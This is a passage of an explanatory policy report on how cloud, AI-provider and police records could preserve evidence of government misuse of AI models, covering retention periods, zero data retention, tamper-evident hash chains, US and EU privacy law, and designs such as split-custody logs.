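Amazon, Microsoft and Google all keep a management log by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a searchable record of the past 90 days that nobody can alter. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, Azure also keeps entries for 90 days, and customers can't change or delete them. Google Cloud keeps administrative entries for 400 days, and customers can't shorten that period.

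The three logs differ in what they record about AI. Amazon's includes ordinary requests to a model. Google generally treats such requests as data access, and it leaves nearly all data-access logs off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Microsoft records model requests in resource logs, which are also off until the customer sets them up. An investigator might therefore find 90 days of individual requests at Amazon, while Google might have 400 days of entries that show only who set up the service and who had permission to use it.

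Azure's management log is the only place where Microsoft stores the name of whoever created a resource, such as a server. After 90 days the name is gone unless the customer has exported the log. The name of whoever set up Unit 8200's storage in 2022 would have disappeared from the default log years before Microsoft's review. Microsoft keeps sign-in records, which help connect an account to a person, for only seven days on its free tier and 30 days on its paid ones.

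Customers can keep Bedrock's invocation logs for as long as they like, but Amazon leaves logging off by default. Even when it is on, the logs cover only one of the routes into Bedrock. According to AWS, they currently omit calls made through another address, bedrock-mantle. Complete request logs may still not be enough. When Microsoft launched an AI Transparency Initiative with other organisations in November 2026, it acknowledged that organisations often can't reconstruct what happened after a request to a model (Microsoft, 2026).

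Model developers keep some prompts for their own purposes. OpenAI stores most text that passes through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the text to protect someone from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days. Google's policy for its Gemini API gave 55 days in 2025. Records last longer in chat products that save conversations. A conversation on an official's personal Claude account normally stays there until he deletes it, and Anthropic then takes up to 30 days to delete it from its own storage.

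Anthropic keeps business customers' conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as breaking its rules, and it keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. An investigator in 2032 might therefore learn that the classifiers had flagged an account in 2026, but not what the user had written. The longer periods help most in cases of hacking and weapons, which the classifiers are designed to detect. A detective's improper request for a woman's address may look like ordinary police work and go unflagged, and Anthropic would then delete it after 30 days.

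The police unit that transcribed 5,000 hours of telephone calls might leave even fewer records. OpenAI's documentation lists no retention for audio transcription, not even for abuse monitoring. If the unit had used that service, OpenAI would have kept neither the recordings nor the transcripts, and the unit wouldn't have needed a special contract to arrange this.

Invoices last longest because tax and accounting laws require companies to keep them, generally for six years in Britain and eight in Germany. Companies may delete the hourly usage records behind an invoice sooner.

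| Record | On by default? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Management log, AWS | Yes | 90 days, unless the customer saves a copy |
| Management log, Microsoft | Yes | 90 days, unless the customer saves a copy |
| Administrative log, Google Cloud | Yes | 400 days |
| Data-access logs, Google Cloud | No, with one exception | 30 days once on; a customer can usually choose 1 to 3,650 |
| Invocation log, AWS | No | As long as the customer chooses |
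| Prompts and answers, OpenAI interface | Yes, for most services | Usually up to 30 days |
| Audio transcription, OpenAI interface | No | Not kept |
| Prompts and answers, Anthropic interface | Yes | Usually up to 30 days |
| Flagged conversations, Anthropic | Yes | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for flagged conversations, Anthropic | Yes | Up to 7 years |
| Prompts and answers, Google's Gemini interface | Yes | 55 days in 2025 |
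| Invoices | Yes | Several years, depending on the country |

### How long misuse goes unnoticed

Most of the misuse cases described earlier didn't involve a hosted AI model, but they give an idea of how late an AI inquiry might begin. The last column of this table lists the records kept by default that could still cover the first day of similar misuse through an AI service.

| Case | Delay before it came to light | Records that could still cover the first day |
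|---|---|---|
| Keys stolen from a three-person agency | About a day | Any that were switched on |
| Tapping of the Greek government | About 7 months | Google's administrative log, flagged conversations, invoices |
| Alleged camera searches by a former officer in Georgia | More than 18 months before his arrest | Flagged conversations, invoices |
| Israeli military storage on Azure | About 3 years | Classifier scores, invoices |
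| FBI's exigent letters | More than 3 years | Classifier scores, invoices |
| NSA's bulk collection of telephone records | 7 years | Invoices, in some countries |

Early deletion does less damage if the misuse is still going on. A 90-day log covers the most recent 90 days, so an investigator who interrupted a three-year project would find records of about 8% of it. That might be enough to prove the misuse, but probably not to establish who ordered it or how many people it affected. If the project had ended four months earlier, the log would contain nothing about it. When engineers found the wiretapping software at Vodafone, the company's five-day command log no longer covered the software's installation.

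The inquiry also takes time. Suppose an official misuses a model on 1 March, a colleague reports him on 20 March, and prosecutors obtain a warrant on 10 April. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days will have deleted his by the end of March. If the prosecutors had sent a preservation request on 21 March, the provider would have had to keep his prompts. A journalist can't send such a request, and a congressional committee probably can't either.

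### Zero data retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention because they handle other people's confidential information. It covers only customer content, so the provider can still keep billing information and usage statistics.

OpenAI offers zero retention only to customers it has approved, and even for them it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it notifies the customer in writing first. A customer that was misusing the model would therefore be warned before OpenAI began to keep the evidence.

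In 2026 Anthropic tried to end zero retention for its most capable models. From 9 June, customers had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will succeed, and espionage may look harmless when software checks one message at a time.

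Customers objected: regulated companies couldn't adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI previewed an alternative on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and Anthropic announced a similar one on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, thirty-day retention is still the default for the listed models, including Claude Fable 5.2, but eligible customers can have zero retention while they wait for the new system.

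Both systems let customers store their prompts and answers in a cloud account that they control, under their own encryption keys. Monitoring software examines the text there, looks for suspicious patterns across requests, and alerts the customer if it finds one. The developer's employees can't read the text, though OpenAI does learn the category and severity of each alert. Anthropic's system entered public testing in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system's alerts contain no prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage.

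These systems are better for investigators than zero retention when the customer is the victim. If thieves used a bank's stolen key, the bank could read what they had asked the model to do. The systems are much less helpful when the customer is the suspect. A police force misusing a model would receive the alert about its own conduct and would control the transcripts. According to The Stack, customers store the data under their own retention policies, so the force could also decide when to delete it.

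Investigators could serve a warrant on the cloud company that hosts the storage, but the company might have only encrypted data that it can't read. Lu explains that Amazon and Microsoft customers can keep their encryption keys to themselves.

### Misuse that no outside company records

If a government runs an AI model on its own hardware, investigators might still find invoices for chips or a sharp rise in the electricity bill. These would show how much computing the government could do, but not what the computing was used for.

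Misusers can also keep their requests out of a model developer's records by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If they run it on rented chips, the compute provider still has a bill and perhaps hardware readings, but it has no record of individual prompts unless the misuser creates one. The model only has to be good enough for the job, and transcribing telephone calls doesn't require the most capable one.

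On classified networks, a developer may supply a model without learning how the customer uses it. During the war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said a human makes the final decision.

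The Pentagon or Palantir may have logs that would answer the question, but both have a stake in the answer. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon hadn't released its findings. Anthropic could have provided a useful outside check, but Amodei's answer suggests that it had no records to compare with the other accounts.

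Confidential computing can hide a job from the provider whose machines run it. The processor keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the provider can't read. Before sending any data, the customer asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed report containing a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the fingerprint matches the program the customer expects, the customer releases the decryption key and the job begins. Lu notes that in Amazon's version, maintenance staff have only a restricted set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

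The provider still knows which machines the customer rented and for how long. If somebody keeps the attestation report, an investigator with a copy of an illegal program could compare the program's fingerprint with the one in the report. A match would be strong evidence that the machine had loaded that program, but it wouldn't show what data the program had processed.

Sometimes a supplier could easily keep a record and chooses not to. Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that uses an AI model to write a police report from a camera's audio. The officer edits the draft and signs it. In 2025 EFF reported that Draft One didn't save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

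Without the draft, nobody can reliably tell the officer's words from the software's. If a report described a threat that the suspect never made, the body-camera video might prove the report wrong, but neither a defence lawyer nor an honest officer could prove whether the threat came from the officer or the software.

California responded with a law, SB 524, that took effect in January 2026. It requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report, and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Because the draft's retention period is tied to the report's, no one has to guess how long a dispute will take to arise. If a prisoner challenges his conviction ten years later and the police still have the report, they should have the draft too.

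### Laws that require logs

The European Union's AI Act requires the suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, the logs must also record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. An auditor could use those entries to find searches that no case justified.

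The Act classes several police uses of AI as high-risk. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have required Unit 8200 to log anything. When police run a system on their own servers, they may control the only logs.

These duties haven't taken effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many of their existing systems comply.

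Six months is also shorter than every delay in the table of cases except the one in the stolen keys case. Legislators could set a longer minimum, but European courts have limited governments' power to make companies store records about everyone.

The American proposal of January 2024 would mainly have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep that information for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Companies would also have had to report some large training runs. The rule wouldn't have required them to keep prompts, and it wouldn't have applied to an American police force or intelligence agency.

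Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on training runs. But Lu notes that the proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term. The Department of Commerce might still be able to finish the identity rules under that order, although Lu described them as still a draft in late 2025.

### How a log becomes trustworthy

A surviving log is weak evidence if the suspect could have edited it. One defence is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous code, so changing one entry changes its code and every code after it.

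In a toy version, the police wiretapping unit records how many calls it transcribes each day. It starts with the code 500. To get each day's code, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds that day's number of calls and keeps the last three digits.

| Day | Calls | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 120 | 500 × 7 + 120 = 3,620 | 620 |
| Tuesday | 340 | 620 × 7 + 340 = 4,680 | 680 |
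| Wednesday | 95 | 680 × 7 + 95 = 4,855 | 855 |

On Wednesday evening the unit sends the code 855 to an auditor. A month later, an officer changes Tuesday's entry from 340 calls to 40. Tuesday's code becomes 380 and Wednesday's becomes 755. When the auditor recalculates the codes, Wednesday's no longer matches the 855 she received.

The officer can easily cheat the toy version by also changing Wednesday's entry from 95 to 195, which makes the final code 855 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false log that produces the same code as the true one.

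The auditor's copy of the code is essential because, if the unit held the only copy, the officer could change the log and recalculate every code. Two cryptographers, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, proposed linking timestamps in this way in 1991, and from 1995 their company, Surety, published codes in *The New York Times*. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world. Today a timestamping service can sign a code together with the time it arrived. The service doesn't need to see the log, so the unit could submit a code every day without disclosing whose calls it had transcribed.

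A hash chain can't show that the entries were true when written or that the log was complete. The FBI's search log could have had a perfect hash chain and still left out every use of the filter that let agents avoid logging their searches. Billing records can help reveal missing entries. If Amazon charged the unit for nine million tokens but its invocation log accounts for only six million, the log is missing requests.

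Amazon and Microsoft protect their default logs from the customer for 90 days, but a customer that wants a longer record has to save a copy, often in storage it controls. A suspect may then be able to delete the only copy that goes back far enough. Amazon offers two remedies: signed hash chains for saved logs, and a storage lock that even the account's owner can't remove before a set date. The customer has to switch both on before the misuse begins, so an overseer should insist on them when an agency signs its contract, and preferably have the logs sent to an account the agency doesn't control.

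### Using the records in an American court

American courts readily accept routine company records as evidence. They normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for records that a business created at or near the time of an event, as a regular part of its work. A cloud bill should easily qualify. Courts often don't treat automatically generated entries as hearsay, because no person made a statement.

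An employee responsible for the records can certify how the company made and kept them, so the provider doesn't usually have to send a witness. Since 2017, a qualified person has also been able to certify that a computer system produces accurate results, or that a digital copy matches the original, typically because the two have the same hash. The other side can still challenge the record by showing, for example, that the suspect's own staff could edit it.

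Prompts are harder to authenticate than bills. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a certificate from Facebook wasn't enough to authenticate a set of chats, because Facebook didn't verify or rely on what its users wrote. The company could confirm only that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times. The court still accepted the chats because prosecutors had other evidence that the defendant wrote them.

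The same reasoning would probably apply to an AI model. Anthropic could certify that an account sent a prompt at 10:14, but prosecutors would need something else, such as a staff roster or a building pass, to show that the detective typed it. If they succeeded, the hearsay rule wouldn't stop them from using his own words against him.

Microsoft's published summary of its Azure review probably wouldn't count as a business record, since the company wrote it in response to a dispute. In 1943 the Supreme Court excluded a railway engineer's statement about an accident for a similar reason. A prosecutor would do better to ask Microsoft for the storage bills and e-mails that its reviewers read.

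Hashes might also have simplified the dispute over the Shin Bet's recordings. If the agency had recorded a hash of each original before it lost access, an expert could have compared those hashes with hashes of the FBI's copies. A match would have shown that the copies were exact, but prosecutors would still have had to prove who was speaking.

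## What keeping the records costs in privacy, and how to limit it

Records that nobody can delete or alter are as useful to an abusive government as to the people investigating it. For example, an analyst in a police wiretapping unit who suspects that her colleagues are intercepting calls without warrants might ask the unit's AI assistant which law applies and how to contact an inspector general. A log of that conversation might help an auditor prove two years later that the unit's staff knew about the problem, but the unit's chief could read it the next morning and find out who is about to report him.

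Agencies have used communications records to look for their critics before. The FBI obtained reporters' telephone records and searched Section 702 data for protesters and political donors. The Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren cites such searches in arguing for the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Chatbot logs could reveal far more than a list of calls. EFF compares the intimate detail in a single chat thread to that in a handwritten diary, and warns that people would hesitate to use AI to learn or seek help if their conversations had no privacy protection.

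Reading such logs in bulk used to require a large staff. In the *New York Times* case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chatbot conversations. At a minute per conversation, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 167 years to read them. A small AI model costing ten cents per million tokens could read them all for about $4,000, if each conversation contained 2,000 tokens.

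### What the US Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means police need a warrant. For decades it did little to protect information people had given to companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer couldn't reasonably expect privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

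The Court declined to extend the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's mobile had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal where a person goes and nobody can take part in modern life without creating them. It left open whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

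The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose whose phones were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first produced location records, without names, for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union. The police picked nine to examine more closely, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

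The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Google's Location History, and that two hours of data were too little to matter. The Court rejected both arguments, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location records to e-mails and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

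*Chatrie* probably protects a person's chatbot conversations too, since they resemble e-mails much more than cancelled cheques. Best Lawyers also expects Kagan's reasoning to affect AI. But no federal court appeared to have decided the question when the Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), almost two months before the ruling. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had recently held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches. A court that agreed might treat prompts the same way.

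Bills have weaker protection. The Supreme Court distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* in *Chatrie* without overruling them, and a cloud bill looks a lot like a bank statement. Before the ruling, Lu concluded that the third-party doctrine probably still covered figures such as how much computing a customer bought, because providers record them for their own business.

Lu thinks encrypted files deserve more protection because encrypting a file is like locking a briefcase, and courts have long protected locked containers. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to translating a text, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. *Chatrie* didn't involve encryption, but it supports Lu's conclusion on different grounds, since Kagan's comparison with e-mails doesn't depend on whether the data is encrypted.

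A law that makes companies search their customers' data can also turn them into agents of the government. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrain private companies, so Google may scan its own servers for images of child abuse and report what it finds. Courts have accepted this partly because no law makes Google scan. Lu argues that if a law made compute providers inspect training data, courts might apply the Fourth Amendment to those inspections. Courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when only software has flagged it. AI companies could face the same dispute, because their classifiers flag conversations that no employee has read.

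Lu also relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The government can generally require a company to report plain facts, such as how much computing a training run used. It would be harder to require a provider to judge whether a model could help hackers, because that is partly a matter of opinion. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would make it contradict its own promises about privacy. This argument is the weakest part of the analysis, because many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a task. Apple had a similar dispute with the FBI in 2016 over unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled it.

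### Searching for an unknown user

*Chatrie* also leaves open when police may search everyone's records for an unknown person. In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case obtained a warrant for the account of whoever had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The suspect had described the prompt to an undercover investigator. The Congressional Research Service says this may have been a reverse prompt warrant.

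A search for people who had asked such an odd question was unlikely to expose many innocent people, but a warrant for everyone who had asked how to report a police officer would produce a list of people critical of the police. Stanford CIS reports that the law professor Paul Ohm thinks that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment.

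A complete ban would also protect abusive officials. A woman who suspects that a police officer has looked her up, but doesn't know which one, needs somebody to search the logs for her name. A legislature could allow that search within a police force's own account but forbid it across the public's accounts.

### The Reform Act's warrant rule

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require federal agencies to get a warrant before making a company disclose what a person typed or said to a chatbot, or how the chatbot replied. The bill would also generally stop the cloud company hosting a chatbot from giving records about the chatbot's users to a government, so investigators couldn't avoid the warrant by going to that company.

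Two exceptions in the bill would help people investigating the powerful. The bill's changes wouldn't limit Congress's power of inquiry, so a provider would have trouble using them to refuse a committee's subpoena. They also wouldn't affect existing powers when the user is an employee of the provider acting in that role, so if an AI developer's staff misused an unreleased model in their work, the new warrant rule wouldn't protect their conversations with it.

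The bill would also require better records of federal employees' searches of Section 702 data. For each search, the agency would have to record the terms, the date, who ran it and why. The definition of a search covers automated searches and searches within results that an agency has already retrieved, so it should include the FBI's unlogged filter. If software ran a search, including an AI assistant, the agency would have to attribute it to the employee who caused it.

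The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the warrant rule would still let providers voluntarily give the government data other than locations without a warrant. It suggests that Congress at least require the user's informed consent. The changes to the Stored Communications Act also apply only to federal agencies, so state and local police would keep their current powers.

Senator Wyden introduced the bill on 12 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. As of August, the bill tracker Modern Action listed no further action. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

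### European limits on keeping records

American courts have mostly considered when the government may obtain records. The Court of Justice of the European Union has also limited when governments may make companies keep them. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, and keep the records for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down the directive because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime, and did too little to control access.

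In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court applied the same principle to national laws. Governments can't require general retention of this kind to fight crime, but they can require companies to keep records about particular groups or places to fight serious crime. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) added an exception that lets a government order general retention for a limited time when it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order, and the government must justify any renewal. The court also rejected a general duty on hosting companies to keep personal data about their users.

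A European law that made AI companies keep everyone's prompts would therefore probably fail. A law that required logs only from police forces would have a better chance, because it would target particular users with unusual powers. It would still need safeguards for the people named in those logs.

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has made it easier to obtain records that still exist. Authorities investigating a crime in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve any order to produce content, and the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and extend that by 30, but the regulation doesn't require providers to keep records in advance.

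The regulation is much less useful against a foreign government. When a provider stores data for a public authority, only the country where that authority is located can issue a production order for the data. A Dutch prosecutor couldn't use one to get a Hungarian police force's prompts from a provider in Ireland. On its face, the rule would also have prevented a production order for the Israeli military's recordings on Azure, so a European prosecutor would have had to rely on other laws.

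### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and its lawyers worried that users who had got around the paywall would delete their conversations. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. This led Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

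According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as business customers who used its API without zero data retention. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The order therefore stopped ordinary users from erasing their conversations but would not have affected the privacy of a government agency with a zero-retention contract.

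District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved.

The parties also fought over which conversations OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it had, but later objected to producing all of it and offered to search it for relevant conversations. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes her early December 2025 decision to stand by that order. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which is close to the logic of the third-party doctrine. The rulings on the logs didn't decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

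OpenAI said that 99.99% of the 20 million conversations the news organisations received had nothing to do with the case. If so, only about 2,000 were relevant. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* notes that most of the conversations belonged to people who were not involved in the lawsuit. Removing account details may not hide their identities, because people tell chatbots their names, employers and illnesses. For example, the Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned had hidden their location but told Claude where they worked.

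The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it included no conversation that began while the preservation order was in force. The order may have saved some older conversations that users tried to delete during that time. Even so, keeping the public's deleted conversations for more than four months seems to have added little to the main body of evidence. Wang could have ordered OpenAI to keep a random 1% of deleted conversations, which would have been enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles.

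Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *The Surveillance State*, a law firm's critique of the order, warns that the government could later obtain the archive with a basic subpoena. OpenAI insists on a warrant for content, which makes that less likely. But police with a warrant could have found conversations that users had deleted and only the order had preserved.

### Keeping evidence with less exposure

A provider can avoid most of these problems by not keeping the records itself. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. If an AI company did the same with a police force's prompts, and the force was later suspected of misusing the AI, the force would have the only copy of the evidence.

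Under preservation on suspicion, the provider deletes records on its normal schedule until somebody with authority tells it to freeze a particular account. Customers outside the inquiry lose no privacy, but the investigator gets only what the provider hasn't yet deleted, which may be very little if the misuse took years to come to light. Legislators could allow earlier freezes by letting inspectors general and legislative committees freeze an agency's records before they have enough evidence to read them.

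Another approach is to report only totals, such as chip-hours or hours of audio per month. Lu favours limiting reports to such objective figures, and describes chips that could report how much computing a customer used, and where, without revealing the data. Totals can still expose individuals if the group is small. An hourly figure for an office with one employee, for example, shows when she works. Reporting monthly, and only for groups above a minimum size, would prevent this.

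With only totals, the investigator can't see names or purposes. She could still compare the wiretapping unit's 5,000 hours of transcription with its warrants, but she couldn't pick out a detective's five searches for his former wife. Lu acknowledges that regulators may have to choose between figures that are easy to measure and information that better indicates danger.

A provider could also delete each prompt and answer after 30 days but keep a hash, a short code computed from the text, with the time and the account. If a whistleblower later produced a transcript of an intercepted call, an investigator could hash it and look for a match, though even a changed comma would prevent one. A match would show that the unit's account had handled exactly that text on that date, so the unit couldn't plausibly call the transcript a forgery. Without a copy of the text, the investigator couldn't read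 it from the hash and would learn only when the account was used.

Hashes of short entries need extra protection. Nobody can calculate a telephone number directly from its hash, but a thief could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and see which one matched. A graphics card can calculate billions of hashes a second, so this would take seconds. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and having somebody else keep the random numbers.

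With split custody, the provider keeps the full log in encrypted form, and nobody holds the whole key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In a toy version, the key is the number 40. The provider's software secretly chooses another number, 7, and adds it to the key once, twice and three times to make three shares:

- The provider gets share 1, which is 47.
- A court gets share 2, which is 54.
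- An inspector general gets share 3, which is 61.

Any two of them can recover the key. If the provider and the inspector general compare shares, they see a rise of 14 over two steps, or 7 per step. Subtracting 7 from the provider's 47 gives 40. The provider alone can't tell whether 47 is 40 plus 7 or 30 plus 17. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

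The wiretapping unit's chief couldn't browse this log for whistleblowers, and a thief who broke into the provider's storage would find only encrypted text. The log would also survive some political interference. If the government fired the inspector general and destroyed his share of the key, the court and the provider could still open the log together. An auditor would have the complete record, but she would have to wait for two custodians to agree to open it before she could look for suspicious patterns.

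Investigators can also open a log in stages, as the police did in *Chatrie* when they began with records without names. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the police had chosen whom to examine further without returning to a judge. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine they chose had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital, so leaving out the names gave limited protection. A better procedure would require a judge's approval at each stage.

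Public logs of who searched the records expose officials' conduct rather than the public's, and outsiders have used Flock's audit logs for this purpose. The Reform Act would make judges report every warrant or order for stored records, including which agency applied for it and which provider received it. The court system would publish an annual summary. The *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026*, another bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the government to eventually notify people whose records it obtained and would ban indefinite sealing of surveillance orders.

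A public log has to omit the name of the person searched for, and it may have to be published months late so that suspects don't learn of an active investigation. Outsiders therefore can't immediately check whether a particular search was justified. Officers could also enter vague reasons for their searches, as with Flock.

The next table compares the designs for three kinds of misuse when an inquiry begins two years after the misuse started. It assumes that the provider deletes prompts after 30 days unless the design requires otherwise.

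| Design | Unreported training run, now finished | Unauthorised transcription, still going on | Detective's searches, now finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation on suspicion | Bills, but perhaps no chip readings | The last 30 days | Probably nothing |
| Aggregate metrics | Chip-hours, and perhaps measured load | Monthly hours to compare with warrants | Nothing useful |
| Fingerprints | Little | Proof that a leaked transcript is genuine | Confirmation, if somebody has the exact prompt |
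| Split custody | Chip readings, if the log includes them | Full log, if two custodians agree | Full log, if two custodians agree |
| Public search logs | Nothing | Nothing, unless the rule covers transcription | Who searched, when and the stated reason |

### Whether state agencies deserve less privacy

The constitutional protections in *Chatrie* exist to protect people from the government. A police force can't use them to hide its conduct from the legislature that funds it, and it can agree by contract to monitoring that the state couldn't impose on a citizen. This answers much of Lu's objection to decryption, because if an agency agrees to share its encryption key with a court before it starts using a model, the provider doesn't have to build a backdoor.

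Individual officials keep some privacy at work. In Ontario, California, a police officer repeatedly ran up extra charges by exceeding the limit on his city-issued pager, so his chief had the department request transcripts from the provider. In one month, at most 57 of the 456 messages he sent or received during working hours were about work. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the search was reasonable because the city had a legitimate reason for it and had looked at only two months of messages. But a lower court had held that the provider broke the Stored Communications Act by giving the city the transcripts, and the Supreme Court didn't review that ruling. The Reform Act would let a provider give stored messages to the customer it stores them for, which would make it easier for the new head of a federal agency to investigate their predecessor.

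Agency logs are also full of other people's private information. A public hospital's prompts contain its patients' histories, and the wiretapping unit's transcripts contain the words of everyone who called a suspect. Foreign spies would want a list of the people a police force was watching. The intruders in Greece turned a lawful wiretapping function against the government it was meant to serve. It is reasonable to deny an agency secrecy about its own conduct, but the people in its files should have at least as much protection as they would if a private company held the files.

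The amount of monitoring should depend on what an agency can do to people. A police force that can arrest people or an intelligence agency that can intercept their calls needs more scrutiny than a public library. For agencies with those powers, a legislature could forbid zero data retention unless custodians outside the agency hold an encrypted log. The provider would send monthly totals to an overseer, who could ask the custodians to open the log if the totals didn't match what the agency reported. The rule would also have to cover the agency's contractors, or the agency could avoid it by having a contractor open the account. The short retention periods for personal chatbot use would stay as they are.
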